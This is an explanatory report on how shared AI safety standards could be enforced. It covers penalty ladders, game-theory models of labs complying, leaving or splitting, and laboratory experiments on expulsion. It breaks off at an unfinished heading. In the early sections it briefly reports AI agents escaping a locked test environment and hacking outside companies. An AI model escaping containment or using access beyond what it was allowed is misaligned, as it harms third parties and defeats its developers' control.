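# Enforcement of shared safety standards across AI labs, and when it leads to splits

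## Shared safety standards, the bodies that keep them and the penalties they use

A shared safety standard is a safety rule or commitment that several competing organisations accept. Chemical makers and nuclear utilities have kept such standards for decades, usually through a coordinating body, which is an association, consortium or treaty organisation that writes, maintains or enforces the standard. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, have also made common commitments. If the others punish a company for breaking a rule it agreed to, that company may start complying again, or it may leave and help set up a rival standard. The industry would then have two sets of rules, and every developer could pick the easier one.

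The AI arrangements are new. Individual companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one triggers. METR counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Governments have brokered pledges, including the commitments sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027, though its enforcement powers remain undefined, as Stan reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

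The consequences for a company that breaks these rules are not yet settled. President Donald Trump called the Accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A signatory that skipped its audit would break its commitment without breaking any law.

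### Why competitors want a common standard

Safety takes time and money. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training in response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Amodei is not a neutral source on Anthropic's sacrifices, but people at rival companies describe the same pressure. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, and signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no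 lab can realistically slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all labs hold back, but a lab that holds back alone loses ground. A shared standard removes that disadvantage, provided that rivals keep to it.

Companies also lose market value after accidents they did not cause. The best measurements come from the American chemical industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King tracked other firms' share prices over the five days after each of a series of industrial accidents. Before 1984, when a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, an average accident cost other firms with operations in the same industry about 0.3% of their share price. After Bhopal the figure rose to about 1.1%. It fell to almost nothing after the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental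 and safety codes. Barnett and King say the firms shared a "reputation commons", because outsiders cannot easily tell a careful firm from a careless one and so mark down the whole industry.

American nuclear operators had reached the same view after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves, and its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

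The chemical figures measure what investors thought, which may have little to do with how safely firms ran their plants. Barnett and King take no position on whether losses this small drove firms to organise. Fear of another Bhopal is the more likely reason. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traces Responsible Care to the industry's poor public image and its members' hope of repairing it. Members got no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did. A firm could stay outside, avoid the cost of following the codes and still benefit from the calmer market, so the benefit that motivates firms to create such a body also goes to those that never join.

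Both motives are present in AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) identifies a race for market share that distorts research spending, and a collective problem because an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for an insurance mandate, which gives Trout an interest in finding that the market needs correcting. A milder version of the collective problem appeared in 2026, when Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. The Accord then committed its six signatories, which also included Google, Nvidia and xAI, to prevent their models from hacking into other systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

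But the two motives favour different kinds of policing. A company that fears being undercut wants its rivals' cheating found and heavily penalised, while one that fears for the industry's reputation may prefer that outsiders not hear of it. A coordinating body has to satisfy both, and its choice of penalties shows which motive carries more weight.

### The ladder of penalties

Enforcement means any penalty that others impose on a member for breaking the standard, from a bad mark in a public table to removal from the group. Several of the examples below come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that polices its own industry, and FINRA does so under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SAFA's founders have taken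 FINRA as their model. The penalties are listed roughly from mildest to harshest.

1. Private peer review: INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each American nuclear plant, and reports to the plant's owner in confidence.
2. Publication of results: the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from an outside non-profit, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.
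3. Suspension: among the cases in FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025) is a six-month suspension from supervisory roles for a man at a Salt Lake City brokerage, who has appealed to the SEC.
4. Loss of a certificate or mark: the same decision would require him to pass an examination again before he could resume work as a supervisor.
5. Expulsion: FINRA removed the brokerage Reid & Rudiger from membership and barred its cofounders, as FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* records.
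6. Referral to a gatekeeper or government: in 2024 FINRA sent 1,369 referrals for suspected market abuse to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

A gatekeeper is an actor outside a member's control that can deny the member something it needs, such as insurance, a licence or market access. Fines can rank almost anywhere in severity among the penalties, depending on their size.

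FINRA can use all of these penalties, but it seldom uses the harshest on firms. Between 2020 and 2024 it filed 3,673 new disciplinary actions, suspended 16 firms and expelled 19. It barred individuals more often, including 182 in 2024 alone. These counts leave out the many investigations that ended in informal action or none, so they understate how often FINRA responds mildly.

The same penalty can also be much more severe in one industry than in another. American law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm loses its business, and a firm that dislikes the rules cannot resign and keep trading. SAFA's founders plan to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A developer expelled from such a body could keep selling its models. Unless an insurer, a large customer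 or a government then refused to deal with it, expulsion would only bring publicity. An AI safety body could copy FINRA's rules much more easily than the legal requirement that backs them.

Some bodies have almost no penalties for members that break their standards. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* recounts that Responsible Care made its codes a condition of membership in the trade association but had no effective outside inspection and no means of sanctioning firms that ignored them. Under the criteria in Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must show that it reviews the safety of its models, that those reviews may delay or suspend a release, and that it will fund the Forum's work for at least three years, but the criteria likewise include no penalty for a member that later falls short. Trout judges the Forum to be far from an INPO,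 which seems right with respect to enforcement.

### What can follow a penalty, or the threat of one

Six outcomes recur in the history of coordinating bodies. They differ in who makes the decision and in what becomes of the standard.

| Outcome | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | A member keeps the standard, or returns to it after a penalty | The member |
| Dilution | The standard becomes weaker, in its text or its application, so that members stay | The body, often under pressure from members |
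| Exit | A member leaves | The member |
| Refusal | An organisation never joins, or signs only part of the standard | The outsider |
| Expulsion | The body removes a member against its will | The body |
| Split | Those who left, refused or suffered expulsion found a rival body or a rival standard | The founders of the rival |

Dilution is the hardest of these to see because outsiders can mistake it for compliance. A body that every company has joined, and whose rules no member has broken, may have few demanding rules left. Standards can also weaken without anyone rewriting them. Some AI companies' policies allow them to judge a new model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, a practice that GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls unusual. If several companies do this, one careless release can lower the standard for the rest.

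A member that expects to be expelled can resign first, and the records will then show a voluntary departure. Anyone who counts only formal expulsions will therefore underestimate how often enforcement drove a member out.

A company can refuse one shared standard and join another. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Yet Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and Zuckerberg signed the Accord. A self-regulatory body cannot use penalties against a company that refuses to take part, because it can bind only its members, as Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* (2026).

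A split requires a rival body that companies can join instead. A company that simply resigns leaves a gap in the standard's coverage, which may be serious, but the other companies still have no other body to join. Once a competing body exists, members can compare terms, and later threats of expulsion lose some of their force. Staff who leave one company to found another do not cause a split in this sense. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and their departure created a new competitor but did not divide a coordinating body. The two companies went on to found the Frontier Model Forum together.

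### Strict standards and orthodoxies

Critics of common rules often worry less about a split than about a body so cohesive that nobody can question it. A standard counts as an orthodoxy when it requires a particular belief or method, punishes dissent even where no harm is shown, and resists contrary evidence.

A standard can be strict without being an orthodoxy. For example, a rule could forbid companies to release a model above a certain level of capability until outside auditors have tried and failed to break its safeguards. The rule could delay a company's release by months, and a company that broke it could be expelled. It would still be an ordinary strict standard if companies could build the safeguards however they liked, say publicly that the threshold was foolish, and get it changed by producing good evidence. But a body would be enforcing an orthodoxy, even with a mild penalty, if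 it prescribed one training technique and withdrew certification from a lab whose researchers published results against that technique, without examining the results.

The second condition is hard to apply to AI safety, where many rules are meant to prevent harm before it occurs. Precaution can justify punishing a company for its conduct, such as releasing an untested model, but not for its opinions, such as arguing that the test is useless.

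The Frontier Model Forum already includes an element of belief in its membership criteria, which require members to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose both public safety and societal risks. This only partly meets the first condition, since the criteria attach no penalty to a later change of mind. A strict rule and an orthodoxy are likely to lose different members. A costly rule drives out companies that find it too expensive, while an orthodoxy can also drive out companies that think it is wrong, some of which may be the most careful in the group.

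### What the evidence can show about a body this new

Formal theory can isolate a mechanism and state the conditions under which a penalty keeps members in or pushes them out, but its conclusions depend on its assumptions, for example that members can see who cheated. Laboratory experiments let researchers change the penalty while holding everything else constant, which is impossible in a real industry. The experiments are less realistic, however, because the participants are usually volunteers playing for small sums, with no shareholders and no product to sell.

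Statistical studies use data from real firms, but those firms choose whether to join. In the chemical data, members of the trade association tended to have more assets, concentrate more on chemicals and work in sectors with more toxic emissions. Barnett and King corrected for such differences as far as they could, but acknowledge that their correction misses unmeasured influences that change over time. They also warn against "bad functionalism", which means inferring an institution's purpose from a problem it might solve, without checking conditions before and after the institution appeared. The same mistake is easy to make about why members stay in a body. They may stay because of its penalties, despite them, or because the law gives them no alternative.

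Histories of earlier standards bodies are better for showing the order of events and the motives behind them, including who threatened what, who left, and what the others did next. However, few such histories exist, and the best-known bodies had legal backing or powerful gatekeepers that AI developers do not yet face. Court decisions establish what a standards body may lawfully do to a member, but they cover only disputes that went to court, so they leave out companies that left quietly.

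The AI companies' own record is the most directly relevant evidence, but also the thinnest. On 3 December 2026 the Accord's signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The record can show how companies negotiate, sign, weaken or decline to join a standard, but not yet how they respond to a penalty under the Accord, because none of them has reached a deadline.

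## What game theory says about strict rules, cheating and leaving

No signatory of the White House Accord has faced a penalty yet, so predicting how AI companies would respond to one means working out what each would gain or lose by complying, cheating or leaving. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices, in which one party's best move depends on what the others do.

A lab stays in a coordinating body as long as the benefit of membership is at least equal to the net cost of complying. The benefit could be a better reputation, cheaper insurance or easier sales to cautious customers. The net cost is only what the rules add to the lab's normal spending, so it is low for a lab that would test its models thoroughly anyway, even if those tests are expensive.

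### Losing one lab, or losing all of them

Suppose five labs, A to E, are deciding whether to belong to a body, and membership is worth 4 to each. Strictness is a single number, and each lab's net loss from the rules rises in proportion to it. Lab A loses 1 for every unit of strictness, while lab E, which has built its business on fast releases, loses 8. Dividing 4 by a lab's loss per unit gives the strictest rules it will accept.

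| Lab | Net cost per unit of strictness | Strictest rules it accepts | Members at that strictness | Strictness times members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 8 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| D | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4 | 6.4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The last column is a crude measure of total safety. To keep all five labs, the body can set strictness no higher than 0.5, for a total of 2.5. If it lets E leave, it can raise strictness to 1.6 and the total to 6.4. Stricter rules than that lower the total. At a strictness of 2, D also leaves and the total falls to 6, and if the rules are so strict that only A stays, the total is 4.

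Heavier fines would not change these numbers. A fine makes cheating less attractive than complying, but a member can leave instead of doing either. At a strictness of 1.6, E would lose 12.8 by complying and gain only 4 from membership, so it would leave however large the fine. E would stay only if being outside the body carried a penalty of at least 8.8. Few bodies can impose such a penalty without help from a gatekeeper or a law like the one that keeps brokerages in FINRA.

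Membership may also be worth less when fewer labs belong. Customers learn little from a safety mark that only two companies carry, and a careful lab gets less protection from being undercut. Suppose, then, that membership is worth 0.8 times the number of members. With all five labs inside it is still worth 4, but each departure now makes membership less valuable to the rest. A strictness of 1.6, which held four labs before, now holds none:

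1. With five members, membership is worth 4. E's cost is 12.8, so E leaves.
2. With four members, it is worth 3.2. D's cost is 4, so D leaves, although it would have stayed if E had.
3. With three members, it is worth 2.4. C's cost is 3.2, so C leaves.
4. With two members, it is worth 1.6. B's cost is 2.56, so B leaves.
5. A is now alone, paying 1.6 for a membership worth 0.8, and leaves too.

A strictness of 1.28 avoids this. D then gives up 3.2, exactly what membership in a group of four is worth, and the four labs reach a total of 5.12. But there is almost no margin for error. At 1.3, D leaves and the other three follow one by one, whereas a slight overshoot drove out only one lab when membership had a fixed value.

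Such a body is also hard to start. A lab that joined alone at a strictness of 1.28 would give up 1.28 to gain 0.8, so every lab would rather wait for the others. Treaties often take effect only once a minimum number of countries have ratified them. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, suggests that in most treaties this rule may simply help countries coordinate. The founders of an AI safety body could use the same rule.

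### When the least careful lab sets the risk

Multiplying strictness by the number of members assumes that every lab's care adds to the total, which isn't true for some dangers. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a weakest-link case, in which everyone's protection is only as good as the worst contribution, as when each landowner on a low island maintains one stretch of the sea wall. If AI safety works like this, stricter rules that drive E out don't improve safety. Safety is 0.5 when all five labs are at 0.5, but it falls to zero if E leaves and follows no rules, however strict the others are.

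Everyday harms from different labs' models mostly add up, so each lab that improves its safety reduces the total. If four of five labs make their models less useful to fraudsters or less likely to leak private data, most users are better off, at least until the fraudsters all move to the fifth lab. The weakest-link case fits dangers where one lab's failure is enough to cause the harm, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control.

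These dangers arise only if a model is capable enough to cause them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the risk of disaster depends only on the most advanced firm, so a lagging firm can race without adding risk until it catches up. On that assumption, a safety body can tolerate losing a reckless lab while the lab is well behind, but losing one at the frontier exposes everyone immediately.

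### Depth against breadth

International relations scholars have long argued about whether an agreement can have both demanding rules and many members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, measure the depth of an agreement by how much it changes what its members would otherwise have done. By that measure, a safety standard that every lab already meets has no depth.

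In one game-theory model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each is tempted to keep its own tariff high while the other cuts, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts get deeper. If one country cheats, the other suspends the treaty for a time. A suspension of two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even a permanent suspension can't protect a cut deeper than 37.19%. Deeper agreements generally need harsher punishments, though the exact figures depend on the payoffs chosen for the model.

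Downs and colleagues were arguing against what they call the managerial school, scholars who had found that countries mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars blame most breaches on unclear wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control, and prefer advice and transparency to punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that countries usually choose to sign treaties they can keep without much effort. For example, most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. When the world's trade rules became much more demanding in the 1990s, members also made retaliation against violators close to automatic.

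Oil tankers are a less clear-cut example of how much a penalty can matter. Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but ships discharged roughly three to thirty times the limit. New rules then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, but a missing tank is also far easier to spot than a discharge in mid-ocean, and Downs and colleagues accept that transparency was critical too.

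So a high rate of compliance with the White House Accord would, by itself, be weak evidence that the Accord changed what the six companies do. It would be more useful to know which audits and controls they would have skipped without it.

Downs and colleagues suggest that a smaller group, limited to members that will seldom need to cheat, could set and enforce a higher standard than a larger one, although they say they do not know whether countries really face this choice. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, was more pessimistic about treaties that no outside authority can enforce, concluding that they improve little on having no treaty when many countries share a resource.

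Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, traces the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If eleven countries vote on a single pollution limit, the middle country's preferred limit wins, so admitting reluctant countries weakens the limit for everyone. But many treaties allow members to have different policies, as the Kyoto Protocol did with emissions targets. Gilligan shows that under such treaties, adding a reluctant member need not weaken what the others do.

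In the five-lab example, with membership worth a fixed 4, a body that set each lab's strictness at its own limit would keep all five labs. Their strictness would add up to 10.6, compared with 6.4 under the best uniform rule. But the result for weakest-link dangers would still be 0.5, because lab E would still be at 0.5. Each lab would also have a reason to exaggerate its costs. And if a careful lab had joined to stop rivals from undercutting it, the body would be allowing them to do so.

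### Why a threat to expel may be empty

Economists who study cartels have a test for whether a group can last without outside enforcement. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models a market where cartel members hold back production to raise the price, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. In this model, outsiders always earn more than members. The test has two parts: a cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

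Firms outside a cartel do better than its members, but a firm that leaves lowers the price by producing more, which can wipe out its gain when there are few firms. D'Aspremont and colleagues prove that any industry with a finite number of identical firms has at least one stable cartel, though it may be small. In their worked example, a stable cartel has exactly three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

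Barrett applies similar reasoning to agreements that benefit everyone, including those who never sign. In one example with five countries, each one that holds back loses 4 but produces a benefit of 3 for every country, itself included. If all five hold back, each has a net gain of 11. A country that quits while the others carry on gains 12. The other four could try to deter it by threatening to stop holding back as well, but carrying out the threat would take each of them from 8 down to 0, so they would rather put up with the quitter.

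Others can then quit for the same reason, until only two countries are still holding back. If one of them quits, the other is better off quitting too. Each country's threat to quit if the other does is therefore believable, and both stay. They gain 2 each, while the three outsiders gain 6 each.

Barrett finds that full cooperation among many parties survives only when there is little to gain from it. If holding back costs a country 149 and gives every country a benefit of 1, all 150 countries can cooperate, but each gains just 1. With a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3, each country would gain 446 from full cooperation, but only two would hold back. This result applies to sovereign countries. Barrett points out that companies can sign contracts that courts will enforce, provided that their cooperation is lawful. AI labs could therefore make some of their promises binding.

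A threat to expel a member has the same problem. In the four-lab example, with strictness at 1.28 and membership worth 0.8 times the number of members, expelling any one lab for cheating lowers the value of membership to 2.4. That is less than the burden of membership for at least one of the remaining labs. That lab leaves and the others follow, so a cheating lab that foresees this has little reason to fear expulsion.

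To make the threat of expulsion believable, the body has to set looser rules than the strictest its members would accept. At a strictness of 1.2, it could survive the loss of D but not of any other member. At 0.96, it could survive the loss of any one of the four, but the total would fall from 5.12 to 3.84. Even then, each remaining member would lose 0.8 from an expulsion, so they would be inclined to forgive a cheat who harms them less than that. Laboratory experiments can test whether people do this. Fines and short suspensions have the advantage of not permanently shrinking the group.

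A threat to expel a lab for cheating is more credible when keeping the lab would hurt the other members more than losing it, for example when its scandals are ruining the reputation of a certification mark they all share. But when everyone's safety depends on the least careful lab, expelling a careless lab also frees it from any rules it was still following.

### Rival bodies and the power to complain

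The cartel test covers only one firm leaving at a time. In a split, several members can leave together and set up their own body, so a body that passes the test may still split.

At a strictness of 1.28, D gains nothing from membership, because the burden and the benefit are both 3.2. Suppose that D and E found a rival body with a strictness of 0.1, and that its mark is also worth 0.8 to each member for every member it has. D now gains 1.35 and E gains 0.8. The original body is left with three members, too few to sustain its strictness, and it collapses. To keep D from leaving for this rival, the original body would have to cut its strictness to 0.74. A believable threat to found a rival is enough to cause this dilution.

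D's plan is weak because it assumes that customers will value the lax mark as highly as the strict one. Lerner and Tirole (2006) study this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, where technology owners and sponsors of standards need a certifier to persuade users that their product is good. A tough certifier is more convincing but asks more of the sponsor. Lerner and Tirole conclude that sponsors with a more attractive product choose certifiers that are friendlier to them and make fewer concessions to users, because users want the product anyway. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found patterns in real standards bodies that fit this prediction. The link between a body's friendliness to users and the concessions it required was weaker where sponsors had few bodies to choose from.

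The AI lab with the most capable model has the least need for a strict auditing body's approval, because customers will buy the model regardless, yet that lab's mistakes could do the most damage. A less well-known lab has more reason to submit to a strict body. A lax body may also suffer from adverse selection, attracting mostly the labs with the worst records.

In the example above, D could get weaker rules by complaining instead of leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". A member's complaints carry more weight if it could leave, but if leaving is too easy, it may not bother to complain. Hirschman worried that the members who care most about quality would leave first, and the group would lose its best critics. A fair procedure for challenging rules would give a careful lab a reason to stay when it objects to one, though D could also use it to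 argue for weaker rules. Hirschman also argued that loyalty makes members try voice for longer before they leave.

### Punishing on uncertain evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that every breach is visible. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if someone cheats or if demand is weak. The members cooperate until the price drops below a certain level, then all produce freely for a while before cooperating again.

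In this model, price wars break out whenever demand is weak, even though nobody cheats. The members may know that everyone was honest, but they have to punish low prices with a price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they excused them. Researchers can look for this pattern in the records of real cartels.

An AI safety body would face a similar problem if it judged labs by incidents, leaks or imperfect audits. Suppose one lab in fifty breaks a rule in a given year, and auditors catch 80% of breaches but wrongly flag 5% of honest labs. About three quarters of the labs they flag would be innocent.

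False alarms also force a body to loosen its standard if it wants to keep its members. When membership was worth a fixed 4, lab D was only just willing to stay at a strictness of 1.6. A 5% chance each year of an undeserved fine of 4 makes membership worth 0.2 less, so D leaves unless strictness falls to 1.52. Better evidence reduces false alarms, which lets the body keep stricter rules without losing members. Permanent expulsion is a poor penalty when false alarms happen, because it eventually removes honest members.

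### Models of restraint among AI developers

Fudenberg and Koh apply these ideas to AI. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to advance, from a pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's AI is more capable than safety research can handle. When either firm's AI exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

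The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety research does. Fudenberg and Koh represent the danger of racing as a single number and compare it with two thresholds. The lower threshold, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. The upper threshold, (1 − *g*)α, is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

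If the danger is below 0.5, the firms will not keep pacing. If it is above 1, they will not both keep racing regardless, because one of them would gain by slowing down alone for a while. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can persist. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither wants to slow down alone. In an example with a danger of 0.9, a leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races too. That gap of less than 2% is enough to keep the race going. A coordinating body could do the most good in this range, where each firm mainly needs assurance that the other will slow down too.

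In one version of the model, the threat that any departure will start an endless race keeps the firms pacing. Barrett's objection applies to this threat, because after a small breach both firms might prefer to forgive and start again. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a gentler arrangement, in which the leader waits while the firm that is behind races to catch up, and then both pace. A firm that cheats loses its lead, but cooperation resumes. This works only if safety research is not too far behind.

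Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Labs use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may be slow to learn of a breach. If the rival finds out after a delay of *L*, the cheating lab has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. With *g* = ½, a year's delay gives the cheating lab a lead worth six months of full-speed progress. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside the labs and report on models before release.

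The model has only two firms and no coordinating body, and the only harm it includes from a disaster is lost profit. But it gives a clear reason why transparency about internal models might restrain firms more than larger fines would.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Computing power would keep growing during the pause even if both countries complied, so a country that was behind could secretly catch up with the frozen frontier faster and faster as the pause went on. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power doubles every year and the time a secret project needs shrinks in proportion. A project that would take 24 months at the start of the pause would take three months if it began three years later. Inspections that were frequent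 enough in 2035 could be far too infrequent by 2038. The pause would also lower both countries' development costs and their risk of catastrophe, and these gains could offset the cost of better inspections.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements between two rival powers by how little each would improve the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement that does well on this test may not be the one that best prevents a catastrophe, so its designers could have to accept somewhat more danger to get one that lasts.

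### Pride, ideology and unequal power

These models assume that each party considers only what it stands to gain or lose from the rules. Founders of real companies also want to protect their reputations. A company might leave after a public rebuke, even though it would still benefit from membership, because staying would look like an admission of guilt. Pride can also keep a company in a failing body that its chief executive helped to launch.

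If a lab objects to a rule for ideological reasons, a lower audit fee will not win it over. But shared convictions can also hold a group together. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain if firms care about the harm a disaster would do to society as well as to their profits.

The models also tend to treat the parties as equals. Barrett assumes identical countries, while acknowledging that real ones are not, and d'Aspremont and colleagues give every firm the same costs. In practice, powerful members can punish others more easily than others can punish them. According to figures cited by Downs and colleagues, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it brought under the world's main trade agreement between 1974 and 1994. A small country could not have done the same. In an AI safety body, the other members might forgive the lab with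 the best model for a breach that would get a small lab expelled. Other small labs might then leave because they thought the body unfair, even if the rules themselves were only a small burden.

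## Laboratory experiments on groups that can punish, expel or leave

In laboratory experiments, people often carry out threats to expel cheats, even though in theory such threats may not be credible because expulsion also hurts the members who remain. Most of these experiments use the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to give to a common project. Suppose four players hold 20 points each. The experimenter multiplies their contributions by 1.6 and divides the total equally among all four, so each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player, including the contributor.

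| Players who contribute all 20 points | Each contributor ends with | Each player who keeps everything ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

Whatever the others do, a player ends with 12 more points by keeping all 20 than by contributing them. But if everyone keeps their points, each player ends with 20 instead of the 32 they would get if everyone contributed everything. AI labs are in a similar position if contributions stand for safety spending that benefits the whole industry. When players cannot penalise each other, they usually contribute a little over half of their points in the first round and less and less after that.

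### Expelling the lowest contributors

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) studied 128 students at Brown University in groups of 16. Each player received 10 experimental dollars a round for 15 rounds, and each dollar contributed paid every member 20 cents. Half of the students first played without the power to expel members, and their contributions fell from 67% of their money in the first round to 8% in the last.

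The same students then played a version with expulsion. After each round they saw what everyone had given and could vote to remove anyone. A player who got votes from at least half of the group spent the remaining rounds in a second group, with half the income. Contributions now started at 83% and reached 98% by round 12. The other 64 students played the expulsion version twice, and the second time every remaining member gave everything in rounds 10 to 13.

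Voters paid a small fee for each successful expulsion and lost whatever the expelled player would have contributed. Most groups still expelled between one and four people, although nobody would have voted to expel if all players had cared only about money and known this about each other. Each expelled player was either the lowest contributor in the group or the next lowest, expelled at the same time. Votes that fell short of the threshold worked as warnings, and players who received more of them gave more in the next round.

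Contributions dropped sharply in the final round, after which players could not vote to expel anyone. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that fear of expulsion had kept contributions high and stopped players from learning to trust each other. If a safety body relied mainly on expulsion, its members might stop behaving well once the threat ended.

In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (2005), Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero made expulsion more expensive for the group. They put 96 students in Bonn into groups of six and gave each student 10 tokens a round. Every token contributed paid each member 0.6 tokens, so expelling a member who would have contributed all 10 cost each of the others 6 tokens a round. An expelled player still received 10 tokens a round but took no further part.

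The groups expelled 33 of the 96 students, and almost half of these expulsions happened in the first two rounds. After the early rounds, those who stayed contributed more than 80% of their tokens. The average was still about 70% when expelled players were counted as contributing nothing. In the published version, Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2010) report that expulsion raised earnings overall, though it did not significantly raise contributions in the first and last rounds.

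These groups could withstand losing a third of their members because contributions in this game add up. In a weakest-link game, where the lowest contribution determines everyone's result, the expelled players would have cancelled out the efforts of the rest.

*Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment* describes groups that could choose whether to allow expulsion. A significant share of groups allowed it even when this reduced every player's endowment, and support grew over time.

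### A strict group next to a lax one

Players expelled in the Providence or Bonn experiments had no better group to join. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which 84 people, in groups of 12, chose before each of 30 rounds whether to join a community with sanctions or one without. In the sanctioning community, a member could spend one token to take three away from another member, or give another member one token as a reward.

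At first, 63% of participants chose the community without sanctions. By the last round, 93% were in the one with sanctions, where they contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens. The few who remained in the other community contributed 3.2.

Before round five, members of the sanctioning community earned less than members of the other community (36.7 tokens a round compared with 42.6). After round five, they earned more (47.1 compared with 41.4). A new AI safety body could go through a similar period, when its members pay for audits and disputes while outsiders appear to be doing better. The players could switch communities every round, so those who left early could easily come back. A company that had left in public, or had helped to found a rival body, would find it harder to return.

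*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results met all of the study's criteria for a successful replication in five laboratories. In Oxford and Warsaw, the sanctioning community did not earn significantly more in the last round, and in Oxford only 64% of players chose it.

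Each community shared its contributions only among its own members, so players in the lax community gained nothing from the strict one's cooperation. A safety body may lack this advantage. Only its members can use a certification mark that customers value, but a lower risk of catastrophe benefits everyone.

### Groups that break up and merge

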